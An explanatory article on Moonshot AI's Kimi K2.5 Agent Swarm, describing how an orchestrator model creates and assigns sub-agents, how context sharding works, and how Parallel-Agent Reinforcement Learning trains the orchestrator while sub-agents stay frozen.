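# Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm and Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning

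## What Agent Swarm is and where it came from

Agent Swarm runs many copies of Kimi K2.5, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on one task at the same time. One copy, the orchestrator, plans the task and creates up to 100 other copies, called sub-agents. It assigns each of them a part of the work and combines their answers. Moonshot trained the orchestrator with a method it named Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The company was founded in 2023 and competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model*.

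### The January 2026 release

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. The release post, *Kimi K2.5*, lists four modes on the company's website and app. Instant mode answers at once, and Thinking mode reasons first. Agent mode gives a single copy of the model a set of tools, and Agent Swarm adds sub-agents. Only Agent Swarm was labelled beta, and Moonshot offered free credits for it to subscribers on its more expensive plans.

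At launch, the company said Agent Swarm could use up to 100 sub-agents, make up to 1,500 tool calls in a run, and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. At that maximum speedup, a search that takes one agent 45 minutes would take ten. The 4.5 figure comes from the company's own tests on broad web searches, so it doesn't show the typical speedup on other work.

Moonshot AI describes the 1,500 figure inconsistently. Its release post refers to 1,500 "tool calls" near the top and 1,500 "coordinated steps" further down, without defining the second term. A later post, *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, gives the upper limit as "over 1,500 tool calls". In April, *Kimi K2.6* returned to "steps" when comparing K2.5 with its successor. The two units mostly coincide because a step is usually one tool call. A run that reached both this limit and the limit on sub-agents would leave each sub-agent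 about fifteen calls on average, which is enough for a short task but probably too few for a long investigation.

Many of Moonshot's own examples consist of short errands. In one, a user wants the three leading YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. The orchestrator identifies the niches, then creates 100 sub-agents to search them in parallel. In another, sub-agents find, download and summarise more than 200 essays by the investor Paul Graham and sort them into six folders by topic. A third run turns 40 social psychology papers into a 100-page literature review, with sub-agents responsible for different sections. These tasks suit parallel work because their parts depend little on each other. The literature review is the hardest to divide, since its sections have to be consistent.

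Moonshot AI also recommends the swarm for gathering opinions. For example, three sub-agents can review a user's plan for a new product, one as a sceptical investor, one as a product manager and one as an ethicist. The company argues that agents working independently will reach different conclusions and avoid groupthink. Separate contexts do stop sub-agents from echoing one another. But the sub-agents run on the same model, so they can have the same gaps in knowledge and independently make the same mistake, even when their instructions give them different roles.

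### Agents, tool calls and context

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and connects it to tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code, which is known as a tool call. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or, if it has enough information, the final answer. Each pass through the loop is called a step.

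Before Agent Swarm, Moonshot AI had built a web research agent in which each step depended on what earlier steps had found. *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports that this agent took 23 reasoning steps on average and explored more than 200 web addresses per task.

All of this accumulates in the agent's context, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The context window is the maximum length of the context, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. K2.5 has a context window of 256,000 tokens. The user's request, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and every web page it opens must all fit in this window.

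### Reinforcement learning

Agents of this kind gain much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers need a way to tell good results from bad ones, but they don't have to write out the right sequence of searches in advance.

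The technical report on the model, by the Kimi Team (2026), *Kimi K2.5*, sets out the version that Moonshot uses, both for K2.5 in general and for PARL. For each problem $x$ the model produces $K$ separate attempts, $y_1$ to $y_K$. Training compares the reward of each attempt with the average for that problem:

$$r(x,y_j)-\bar r(x), \qquad \bar r(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r(x,y_j)$$

Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. The two right attempts score 0.75 above the average, so training makes their tokens more likely. The six wrong attempts score 0.25 below it, so training makes their tokens less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the rewards don't change the model, so the useful problems are those it solves only some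 of the time.

Training rewards each attempt as a whole, so it reinforces a pointless search in a successful attempt as much as the search that found the answer. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts. This is a minor problem with one agent and a much bigger one when a hundred agents contribute to a single answer.

Moonshot uses two methods to keep the model from changing too fast. The first is a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the version that produced the attempts. The second leaves a token out of the adjustment if its probability has shifted beyond a set range, which the Kimi Team found essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. A fixed rule supplies the rewards where an answer can be checked, and another model judges open-ended work.

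Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot AI attributes almost all of the gain to reinforcement learning, so it had a reason to trust the approach.

### The model underneath

K2.5 builds on Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. In November, Moonshot followed it with K2 Thinking, a version trained to reason at length. Both handled only text. To make K2.5, Moonshot took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from near the end of K2's training and trained it further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

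K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. It uses only 32 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. The Kimi Team divided large parts of the network into 384 blocks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. Each token therefore takes far less computation than the total size suggests, which helps in a mode that may run a hundred agents for one user. Many agents can share the same loaded weights, each with its own context, so a hundred agents don't need a hundred copies of the model in memory.

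K2.5 is an open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, study it or train it further. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, put the download at 595 gigabytes and expected that two Mac Studio computers, at $10,000 each, could run it. The licence is permissive, with one added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2.5".

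On release day Willison also tested the claim that the model can plan for several agents. He asked it to split the work of building a small software plugin into ten tasks for parallel coding agents. It produced ten realistic tasks and identified which ones depended on others. He did this in an ordinary chat window, so no sub-agents ran. His test supports the claim that K2.5 can divide up a job on request, but it doesn't show how well a swarm would carry it out.

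### Why Moonshot wanted more than one agent

A single agent works one step at a time, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. If a survey of 100 companies takes ten steps per company and six seconds per step, one agent would need 100 minutes. A hundred agents with one company each would need one minute, plus the time to hand out the work and merge the results. Real tasks divide less neatly, and Moonshot's best figure is a 4.5-fold speedup. K2 Thinking could already keep going for hundreds of steps, but the Kimi Team considered the delays of sequential agents unacceptable for large jobs.

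The context window is the other limit. If a web page takes up 5,000 tokens, K2.5's window is full after about fifty pages, while Kimi-Researcher explored about 200 web addresses in an average task. An agent that runs out of room has to summarise its history or delete parts of it, and Moonshot AI says this loses information and harms later reasoning. A sub-agent starts with its own context and returns only its conclusions, so the orchestrator doesn't have to hold all the pages its sub-agents opened.

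Moonshot called these limits "a structural ceiling" on what one agent can do, which was too strong for the context limit. In July 2026 the company introduced a successor with a one-million-token window, described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. By the same arithmetic, a single agent can now hold about 200 pages. It still has to open those pages in sequence, so the larger window doesn't shorten the wait.

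Before K2.5, developers could already divide work among several agents, usually by writing a program that fixed which agents to use and the order in which they acted. This works well for jobs that always have the same structure, but badly when nobody knows at the start how many parts a request will have. Moonshot wanted the model to make these decisions for each request, including whether to delegate at all. The Kimi Team stress that they did not assume parallel work to be better in every case, and relied on training for the model to learn when it helps.

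### Moonshot's account of the origin

Moonshot AI traces the idea to June 2025, shortly after the launch of Kimi-Researcher. By its account, an employee who traded shares as a hobby wanted Kimi to collect stock-market information for her every day. She wrote a Python program that took the model through a series of stages. The model checked the news for broad economic trends, then looked up how many shares had hit the exchange's daily limit on price rises in the past. If certain conditions held, it researched further, and at the end it combined its findings. Each new possibility needed another if-else statement, which tells a program to do one thing if a condition is true and another if it isn't.

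After a hundred lines she stopped and said, "I'm hand-coding a multi-agent system." The model could already use tools and work through long tasks, so her colleagues asked why it couldn't also decide when to split the work and what to delegate. According to the company, Agent Swarm grew out of that question.

The only source for this story is a Moonshot post promoting the product, and it does not name the employee. The story fits the order of Moonshot's releases reasonably well, since the company had just used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi-Researcher which searches to make, and delegation is another action an agent can learn to choose. But the story does not show whether a trained orchestrator divides work better than a good hand-written program. The stock script is an awkward example for Moonshot's case, because fixed programs do well at routines that run the same way every day.

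In the same post, Moonshot AI called the first version an early research preview. Planned features included direct communication between sub-agents and control over how many of them run in parallel. Without these, the system was less like an organisation than the company's comparisons with bosses and employees suggest.

Moonshot AI followed K2.5 with K2.6 on 20 April 2026, K3 in July, and K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Agent Swarm has continued, and the company's help article, *Agent Swarm*, names K3 as the model that now powers it and no longer labels it a beta.

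## How a swarm run works, from prompt to merged answer

An appendix to the K2.5 technical report gives the most detailed public account of a run, listing the tools, instructions and step limits Moonshot AI used in its own tests. The app may use somewhat different settings. In outline, the orchestrator launches a group of sub-agents, receives one message from each, then launches another group or writes the answer.

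### The orchestrator's instructions and tools

When a run begins, the orchestrator's context contains a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, followed by the user's request. In the system prompt, Moonshot describes Kimi as an expert in collecting and organising information, asks it to plan how to finish the task quickly, and lists the tools.

The search tool accepts several queries at once. The browser tools can open web pages and PDFs, click, type and scroll. The orchestrator can also run Python code and shell commands. It delegates work with the last two tools, `create_subagent` and `assign_task`.

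The system prompt has no rule about when to delegate, no target number of sub-agents and no list of roles. The orchestrator has its own search and browser tools, so it can answer a simple question alone. Training shapes whether it delegates, but the tool descriptions also have an influence. In its description of `assign_task`, Moonshot recommends launching several agents at once "whenever possible".

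### Creating a sub-agent and giving it work

Each delegation tool takes two pieces of text, and the orchestrator must supply both.

| Tool | Field | What the orchestrator writes |
|---|---|---|
| `create_subagent` | `name` | A unique name for this kind of sub-agent |
| `create_subagent` | `system_prompt` | The sub-agent's role, capabilities and boundaries |
| `assign_task` | `agent` | The name of a sub-agent it has already created |
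| `assign_task` | `prompt` | The task to carry out |

Calling `create_subagent` saves a name and a system prompt for later use, without starting any work. Calling `assign_task` launches an agent with that system prompt and a specific task. Because the saved prompt is reusable, the orchestrator could write one for a "channel researcher" and use it for twenty different tasks, or write twenty prompts and use each once.

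Each sub-agent then works in its own loop of tool calls. Sub-agents have the search and browser tools, and in one of Moonshot's demonstrations they also ran commands to process video. The technical report mentions the delegation tools only for the orchestrator, so sub-agents do not appear to create sub-agents of their own.

Moonshot AI models a run as a series of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of sub-agents. Each sub-agent returns a single message when it finishes, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent. The orchestrator then has all of the group's messages in its context and can decide what is still missing.

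Moonshot also limited the number of steps. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each sub-agent 100. On WideSearch, where the answer is a large table of facts, the orchestrator and each sub-agent could take 100. On Moonshot's in-house test, the limits were 100 for the orchestrator and 50 for each sub-agent. With only 15 steps on BrowseComp, the orchestrator could do little research itself, so the limit pushed it to delegate.

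Users can follow a run as it happens. According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the screen shows the task list, the sub-agents, the tools in use, the websites visited and each agent's progress. A user can therefore see more of a sub-agent's work than the orchestrator, which receives only the final message.

### Where the roles come from

In its launch post, Moonshot AI illustrated the swarm with sub-agents called "AI Researcher", "Physics Researcher" and "Fact Checker". The orchestrator creates these roles during the run by writing a system prompt for each one, so Moonshot did not have to build them into the system. For a fact-checker, it might write an instruction to compare each claim with an original source and report any it can't confirm.

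All the sub-agents in Moonshot's reported tests ran on K2.5, so a "physics researcher" is the same model as a "fact-checker", with no extra training in physics. Its system prompt can still affect the work, for example by directing it to journal articles instead of news reports.

Other systems fix the roles in advance. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in workplace tasks, has three types of sub-agent: an Explore agent that only reads material, a Coder that writes files and runs commands, and a Planner that breaks up complex tasks. Fixed types are less flexible, but a developer can test each one beforehand and decide what it may do.

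The orchestrator could in principle control more than a sub-agent's instructions. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a benchmark that tests language models as orchestrators, describe each sub-agent $i$ by four choices:

$$\phi_i=(r_i,\,m_i,\,\tau_i,\,c_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the role, $m_i$ the model that runs the sub-agent, $\tau_i$ the tools it may use, and $c_i$ its task or starting context. Moonshot's two tools have fields only for the role and the task, so the orchestrator can't use them to choose a cheaper model for an easy job or to withhold a tool from a particular sub-agent. It can write "do not change any files" into a system prompt, but the sub-agent might fail to follow that instruction, whereas removing its file-editing tool would make the change impossible.

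### An example: 100 YouTube niches

Moonshot AI demonstrated the swarm with a search for the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. The orchestrator had to define the niches before it could create sub-agents and assign each one a niche.

Suppose one of the niches is urban beekeeping. The orchestrator might create a sub-agent named "beekeeping researcher", with a system prompt about finding and comparing YouTube channels. It would then assign a task such as "Find the three urban beekeeping channels with the most subscribers. Give each channel's name, subscriber count, description and link." The sub-agent would run some searches, open the most promising pages and return three short entries. (Moonshot's own prompts may have been different.)

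The other 99 sub-agents would do the same for their niches. The orchestrator would then combine the messages into a 300-row table. Moonshot describes the finished product as a table of channel names, subscriber counts and descriptions, with charts.

Moonshot's accounts of this demonstration give different numbers of sub-agents. The original post gives 100, while Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* gives 300 for the same request with the later model. The current help page includes both figures. With 300 sub-agents, each niche would have an average of three, and Moonshot doesn't explain how they would divide the work.

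The demonstration is limited evidence because Moonshot chose it and its descriptions don't include an error rate for the table. It shows that a swarm can produce an answer of this size, but not how many of the 300 entries are right.

### Context sharding

The YouTube search also shows how a swarm gets around the context limit. If each sub-agent opens ten pages of 5,000 tokens, its context holds 50,000 tokens of web pages, about a fifth of K2.5's window. Together, the 100 sub-agents would read five million tokens, enough to fill a single agent's window about twenty times.

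Those five million tokens stay in the sub-agents' contexts, along with the sub-agents' reasoning, and only the final messages reach the orchestrator. If the messages average 300 tokens, the orchestrator reads 30,000 tokens, or about 12% of its window. Moonshot calls this context sharding because it divides one task's material among many contexts.

Sharding raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If the 100 messages averaged 3,000 tokens, their combined 300,000 tokens would overflow the orchestrator's window. A sub-agent can also run out of context. On BrowseComp, each one could take up to 100 steps, and if half of those steps opened a 5,000-token page, the pages alone would nearly fill its window.

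### How a single agent copes with a full context

A single agent has to make room in its only context. Moonshot AI compares sharding with three ways of doing this, all of which take effect only when the context is filling up.

The mildest method is to hide old tool results. Moonshot used it with a single K2.5 agent on Humanity's Last Exam. When the context passed a set length, the software kept all of the model's earlier reasoning but only the most recent round of tool results. The agent loses the text of pages it read earlier. If it wrote down a channel's subscriber count, it still has the number, but it must reopen the page to check it. Its reasoning also keeps growing, so a long enough run could still fill the context window.

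Summarising goes further and replaces the history with a shorter version. This saves more space but loses whatever the summary leaves out, although a later test by Moonshot AI suggests that the harm can be small. K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp with context compaction, a form of summarising, starting at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% with its full window of one million tokens and no context management. But BrowseComp questions have short answers, so a summary needs to preserve only a few facts. A table of 300 channels would be much harder to summarise without losing something the user wants.

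Discard-all is the most drastic method. Moonshot took it from DeepSeek and used it for single agents on BrowseComp. When the history grows too long, the software deletes all of it, and the agent in effect starts the question again. The agent loses its findings and its record of failed searches, so it may repeat those searches. This can still work for a question with one short answer, because a fresh attempt may take a better route. It would work poorly for filling in a table, because the agent could lose forty finished niches at once. Moonshot reports that on BrowseComp, sharding was more accurate than discard-all and took fewer steps.

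One drawback of sharding is that the orchestrator never sees the sub-agents' intermediate work. Moonshot AI claims that sharding "preserves the complete reasoning process", but that reasoning stays in the sub-agents' separate contexts. The final message is a kind of summary. It has some advantages over an ordinary one, because it covers a narrow task and the sub-agent writes it with the evidence still in context. But unless the message includes the source, the orchestrator can't tell whether the sub-agent read a subscriber count on the channel's own page or on a three-year-old list.

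Connections between subtasks can also disappear. A sub-agent researching camping channels may find one that belongs in the top three for hiking. Hiking is not part of its assignment, so it will probably leave the channel out of its message, in which case the orchestrator has no record that the sub-agent found it.

Better reports reduce these losses. *A Complete Guide to Parallel Agent Systems*, which Moonshot published in August 2026, recommends that each agent return its key findings with evidence, its level of confidence and a suggested next step. However, longer reports use up some of the space that sharding saved in the orchestrator's context.

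### An example: 24 hours of video in 32 files

Sub-agents can also save their results as files, which the orchestrator opens when it needs them. They did this in another demonstration, in which Moonshot AI gave K2.5 a recording of a complete playthrough of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The 24-hour recording came in 32 files totaling 40 gigabytes. The user asked for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player's character reached a new level.

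The orchestrator listed the files and created 32 sub-agents, one per file. The files averaged about 45 minutes of video each. The sub-agents extracted still images, looked for important events and saved their findings in structured text files. The sub-agent assigned the opening video also saved 82 images. It sent the orchestrator a short message with the location of the files and confirmation that the work was complete.

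After reading the 32 text files, the orchestrator picked out the most dramatic moments and launched nine more sub-agents to cut short clips from the videos. It then built the web page itself. A run can proceed in rounds, as this one did because the orchestrator couldn't choose the clips until the first group of sub-agents had described the videos.

The demonstration is weaker evidence that the model decides for itself when to delegate. The orchestrator's reasoning refers to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that includes a rule to use parallel sub-agents for videos of 25 megabytes or more. All 32 files were above that size, so the orchestrator was following a written rule when it created the first group. The second group had very little to decide. In the one assignment from this group that Moonshot printed, the orchestrator supplied the source file, the start and end times, and the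 exact format of a command that it could have run itself.

### Subtasks that depend on each other

Unlike these two demonstrations, many tasks have parts that depend on the results of other parts, so the orchestrator has to run them in the right order.

Kimi gives the hypothetical example of a business dashboard, a web page that displays a company's figures. One sub-agent designs the database, another designs the interface through which programs request data, and a third lays out the page. They can start at the same time, but the orchestrator has to compare their work before any sub-agent builds on it. If the page looks up a value called "revenueTotal" and the interface supplies "total_revenue", the page won't show the figure. Once the names match, a second group can write the charts, the access controls and the tests. Three reviewers then each look for a different kind of problem.

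Each of these checks adds a wait, because the next group can't start until the slowest sub-agent in the previous group has finished. In the worst case, every part depends on the one before it, so the sub-agents work one at a time. The run then takes at least as long as a single agent would, plus the time spent writing assignments and reading reports. Kimi acknowledges that parallel agents add complexity with little benefit in such cases.

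### Vague and overlapping assignments

Even independent subtasks can go wrong if the orchestrator describes them badly. Moonshot's tools give a sub-agent its system prompt and task but have no field for the user's original request or the orchestrator's plan, so the orchestrator must copy in anything relevant from either. The published set-up also gives sub-agents no tool for asking the orchestrator a question. A sub-agent with an unclear task has to guess, and the orchestrator sees the guess only if the sub-agent's final message mentions it.

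The YouTube request has this kind of problem because the "top" creators in a niche could be those with the most subscribers, the most views or the best reputation. A single agent that chooses subscribers can apply that choice to all 100 niches. If the orchestrator doesn't specify a measure, some sub-agents may rank by subscribers and others by views. The combined table would then be inconsistent, even if each list looked reasonable.

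Overlapping assignments waste work. If the list of niches includes both "home cooking" and "cheap meals", two sub-agents may open the same pages and return the same channels, because neither has access to the other's work. The orchestrator can delete the duplicate rows afterwards, but by then both searches have run.

SwarmBench provides some independent evidence that dividing the work well matters more than the number of sub-agents. Of the ten models that Gao and colleagues tested as orchestrators, K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. The researchers conclude that an orchestrator has to avoid needless waiting and repeated work. They used their own software, in which the orchestrator couldn't call tools itself and chose its sub-agents from a fixed set of models, so the result may not carry over exactly to Moonshot's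 product.

### Merging the results

Finally, the orchestrator combines the sub-agents' messages into one answer. The messages may use different formats, leave gaps or contradict each other, so the orchestrator has to reconcile them. If two sub-agents give different subscriber counts for a channel, the orchestrator can compare their sources if the messages include them. Otherwise it has to look up the number itself or send out another sub-agent. A false result is harder to catch when no other message contradicts it.

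Gao and colleagues had a language model score each orchestrator separately on splitting the task, delegating the parts and merging the results. Scores for merging were consistently the lowest, and they fell furthest on writing long documents and filling in tables from web searches. A language model's scores are an imperfect measure, but the pattern is a concern for Agent Swarm, which Moonshot recommends for both kinds of work.

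### No direct communication between sub-agents

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if sub-agents could talk to each other. The camping researcher could tell the hiking researcher about a channel, and the two cooking researchers could divide up their pages. In the K2.5 design, a sub-agent can pass information only to the orchestrator, and only after it has finished.

Moonshot's public descriptions don't clearly show that it has added the direct communication it planned at launch. The K3 launch post doesn't mention it, and the help page for the K3 version still describes sub-agents that think independently and report their key conclusions to the orchestrator. Kimi's August guide lists shared memory among the components of a good parallel system and says that these components "come together" in products like Agent Swarm, but it doesn't explain how sub-agents would read or write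 such a memory.

The closest feature is Claw Groups, which Moonshot AI released as a preview with K2.6 in April. Users can bring in agents that run on different devices and models, and people can take part too. K2.6 coordinates the group and reassigns a task if an agent fails or stalls. Moonshot says that its marketing team uses the system and that the agents share intermediate results. Sharing these results goes beyond one final message per agent, but the user supplies the agents, whereas the orchestrator creates them during an ordinary swarm run.

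Other developers have designed their systems to let sub-agents communicate. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system with a shared message board. The software can change a sub-agent's role, tools and access to the board with each new assignment, so the same sub-agent may browse the web for one task and review findings for the next. Controlling access is useful because agents that read each other's early guesses may all settle on the same answer before looking for alternatives.

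## Training the orchestrator while the sub-agents stay fixed

An orchestrator has to learn when to delegate, how to divide a task and what to write in each assignment. Its sub-agents also have things to learn, such as which sources to trust and what to include in their final messages. In PARL, Moonshot AI trains only the orchestrator and freezes the sub-agents' weights, rather than training both together. It gives two reasons, credit assignment and instability.

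### Why it is hard to train every agent at once

Credit assignment means working out which actions were responsible for a result. Suppose 20 sub-agents each research a company, and one of them makes up a revenue figure. The orchestrator corrects the figure using another source and gives the right answer. If training gives every agent the final score, it reinforces the made-up figure along with the accurate work. If, in another attempt, one sub-agent fails and the final answer is wrong, training also discourages the good work of the other 19.

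As with a single agent, these mistakes partly average out over many attempts, but this takes longer as the team grows. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues that the more decisions one final score covers, the harder it is to tell the effect of any single decision from noise. Zhang argues this informally, without giving a proof or a rate. The difficulty matters for a system like K2.5's swarm, where one run can include 1,500 steps.

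When the orchestrator and sub-agents are trained together, instability arises because each has to adapt to the other while the other is changing. For example, the orchestrator might learn to write brief assignments because its sub-agents fill in the missing details sensibly. If an update then makes the sub-agents follow instructions more literally, the same assignments start to fail. The orchestrator has to adapt, which changes the assignments the sub-agents learn from.

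Zhang cites Dr. MAS, a 2026 study of GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. GRPO became unstable when applied unchanged to several agents, but adjusting the rewards separately for each agent made it stable again. So Moonshot's worry was reasonable, but freezing the sub-agents isn't the only remedy.

### What freezing changes

PARL's sub-agents run from fixed checkpoints saved partway through training. The orchestrator receives a sub-agent's message like a search result, as outside text it can use in its next decision. Moonshot AI calls these messages environmental observations. Training adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens the orchestrator wrote, including its reasoning, assignments and final answer.

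Moonshot therefore doesn't have to decide which sub-agents to reward. The sub-agent that invented a revenue figure isn't being trained, so the team's success can't reinforce its mistake. The orchestrator also has a more stable environment, since its sub-agents' skills don't change during a training stage.

Part of the credit problem remains. An orchestrator that writes 49 clear assignments and one vague one still gets a single score for all 50. That score also depends on luck, because a sub-agent given the same assignment may search well on one attempt and badly on the next.

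It is also hard to tell whether delegating was a good idea. Zhang points out that a successful run with sub-agents doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone from the same starting point. Repeated attempts at a task help somewhat, because the orchestrator may delegate in some and not in others, but those attempts usually differ in other ways too.

### One training iteration

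In each iteration of PARL, the orchestrator attempts a task from the training set $K$ times and can launch frozen sub-agents at any point. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The software scores every rollout, subtracts the average score for that task, and uses the results to update the orchestrator.

Suppose the task is to fill in a table about 40 companies, and the score is the quality of the table on a scale from 0 to 1. Four rollouts might turn out like this:

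| What the orchestrator did | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Searched alone and ran out of steps | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| Created ten sub-agents with overlapping assignments | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Created ten sub-agents with separate but vague assignments | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Created ten sub-agents with separate, precise assignments | 0.90 | +0.35 |

The average is 0.55. The update makes the orchestrator's tokens in the best rollout more likely, including the ones that divided up the companies and described the columns. It makes the decision to search alone less likely. The two middle rollouts have little effect. In the next iteration, the updated orchestrator attempts new tasks with the same sub-agents.

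The reward in the example depends only on the quality of the answer. Moonshot's actual reward adds two terms, explained in the next section, that encourage delegation early in training.

### The policy objective

The update follows a formula that Moonshot uses for K2.5's reinforcement learning in general. It compares two versions of the model, the one in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the earlier one that produced the rollouts, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For the $i$-th token of rollout $y_j$, the ratio of their probabilities is:

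$$\rho_{j,i}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j^i\mid x,\,y_j^{0:i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j^i\mid x,\,y_j^{0:i})}$$

Here $x$ is the task and $y_j^{0:i}$ is the text that comes before the token. A ratio of 1 means that training hasn't changed the token's probability. Each token then contributes this amount to the objective:

$$\ell_{j,i}=A_j\,\mathrm{Clip}(\rho_{j,i},\alpha,\beta)-\tau\,(\log\rho_{j,i})^2$$

Here $A_j$ is the rollout's score minus the average score for the task, as in the last column of the table. Training averages $\ell_{j,i}$ over every token of a task's $K$ rollouts, then over the tasks in the training set, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the result.

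Moonshot does not give a separate formula for PARL. Because PARL excludes the sub-agents' work from training, the average should cover only tokens that the orchestrator wrote. The sub-agents' messages still appear in $y_j^{0:i}$, so they affect the probabilities even though the update does not target them.

$\mathrm{Clip}$ keeps the ratio between a lower limit $\alpha$ and an upper limit $\beta$. Suppose, for illustration, that the limits are 0.5 and 2. If a token's probability has risen from 10% to 12%, its ratio is 1.2 and it contributes normally. If the probability has risen to 25%, the ratio is 2.5, and $\mathrm{Clip}$ returns 2. A slightly higher or lower probability would still give 2, so the gradient is zero and the token's score no longer affects the weights.

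The last term penalizes large changes and is about 25 times as large at a ratio of 2.5 as at 1.2. In the printed formula it lies outside $\mathrm{Clip}$, so it still pulls a token's ratio back toward 1 after clipping has removed the score's influence.

When clipping, Moonshot AI ignores the score for any token outside the range, whether the rollout did well or badly. PPO, an older and widely used training method, still uses the score if the resulting update would move the token back toward the range.

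One reason for this caution is that Moonshot generates rollouts with one set of software and trains the model with another. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the differences add up over long tasks. The system therefore records each token's probability when the model writes it and uses the record to correct for the mismatch.

The formula clips the ratio, but the accompanying text describes limits on the logarithm of the ratio. Moonshot also says that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, which makes sense only if they limit the ratio itself. A token whose probability hasn't changed has a log-ratio of zero, so two positive limits on the logarithm would exclude it.

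### Tasks that strain a single agent

The orchestrator can learn to delegate only if its training tasks include some where delegating sometimes scores better than working alone. Delegating seldom scores better on easy questions, so Moonshot built synthetic tasks where it can. These include wide-search tasks, which need information from many independent sources, and deep-search tasks, which need several lines of reasoning that are combined only late in the run. Moonshot also included tasks modelled on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files.

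An agent working alone would struggle to finish these tasks within the limits on steps and tool calls. Suppose a task needs 300 searches and the limit is 100 steps. Ten sub-agents making 30 searches each could finish within the limit, because Moonshot counts only the steps of the longest-running sub-agent in a parallel group.

The prompts contain no instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel. If they did, it might learn to create sub-agents only when asked, whereas Moonshot wanted it to recognise when a task calls for them. But if Moonshot used the same description of `assign_task` in training as in its tests, every rollout still included a hint to launch several agents at once.

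The training tasks also favour delegation. Moonshot's list includes none on which creating sub-agents would be a mistake, and an orchestrator trained mainly on tasks suited to a swarm may delegate too readily on others. K2.5's other reinforcement learning, on single-agent problems, may have offset this.

### Running the rollouts

PARL needs a lot of computing power because each of the $K$ attempts at a task may launch dozens of agents. To reduce this, Moonshot starts with small models as sub-agents and switches to larger ones later. While the sub-agents are small, the orchestrator can learn the basics of dividing up work, but it may also learn habits that suit weak models, such as splitting a task into tiny pieces, and have to unlearn them later. Moonshot doesn't give the sizes of these models or say when it made the switch.

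The orchestrator and its frozen sub-agents have different weights, so the training cluster has to run both models. Demand for each model changes during a run because the sub-agents are idle while the orchestrator plans, and the orchestrator waits while they work. Moonshot can adjust the ratio of orchestrator copies to sub-agent copies to keep more of the hardware busy.

The training software runs each agent's work as a separate task that doesn't wait for unrelated tasks. A task can start other tasks, so an orchestrator's rollout can start rollouts by its sub-agents. Each task gets its own tools and a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code safely.

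The central manager in Moonshot's agent training system handles up to 100,000 agent tasks at a time, though PARL may have used only part of that capacity. With eight rollouts per problem, each with one orchestrator and 50 sub-agents, a problem would occupy 408 agents, so the full system could work on about 245 problems at once.

### The published training curve

Moonshot AI published a graph of PARL training in which accuracy rises smoothly and parallel work gradually increases with it. We would expect this if the orchestrator were learning to delegate well, and it suggests that training didn't break down.

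Moonshot's graph is weak evidence that parallel work improved accuracy. During part of training, Moonshot rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, so parallelism would probably rise even if it didn't improve accuracy. The orchestrator could also have become better at searching or at writing final answers. Switching to larger sub-agents could raise accuracy by itself, and Moonshot doesn't say whether the graph includes such a switch.

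The accuracy is also measured on training tasks, which Moonshot designed to favour delegation. The graph has no comparison run, such as one in which the sub-agents also learned, so it can't show that freezing them was the better choice. It is also unclear which quantity the graph plots, because the caption refers to training accuracy and the main text to cumulative reward.

### What the sub-agents never learn

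Frozen sub-agents can't adapt to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator often needs sources for numbers, it can learn to ask for them in every assignment, but the sub-agents won't learn to include them unprompted. If the sub-agents tend to stop searching too early, the orchestrator can ask them to continue or send out replacements, but it can't change that tendency.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) identifies a further problem, which appears when a developer uses the newly trained model as both orchestrator and sub-agent. The orchestrator trained with sub-agents from an older checkpoint and now has to work with ones that behave differently. The new sub-agents may also be worse at some things, because the latest updates trained the model to manage a search rather than to carry one out.

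This concern applies to K2.5 because Moonshot trained the orchestrator with sub-agents from earlier checkpoints but describes the sub-agents in its tests as based on K2.5. The effect may be small or even helpful if the final model is better at research than those checkpoints. Moonshot published no test that swaps one set of sub-agents for the other.

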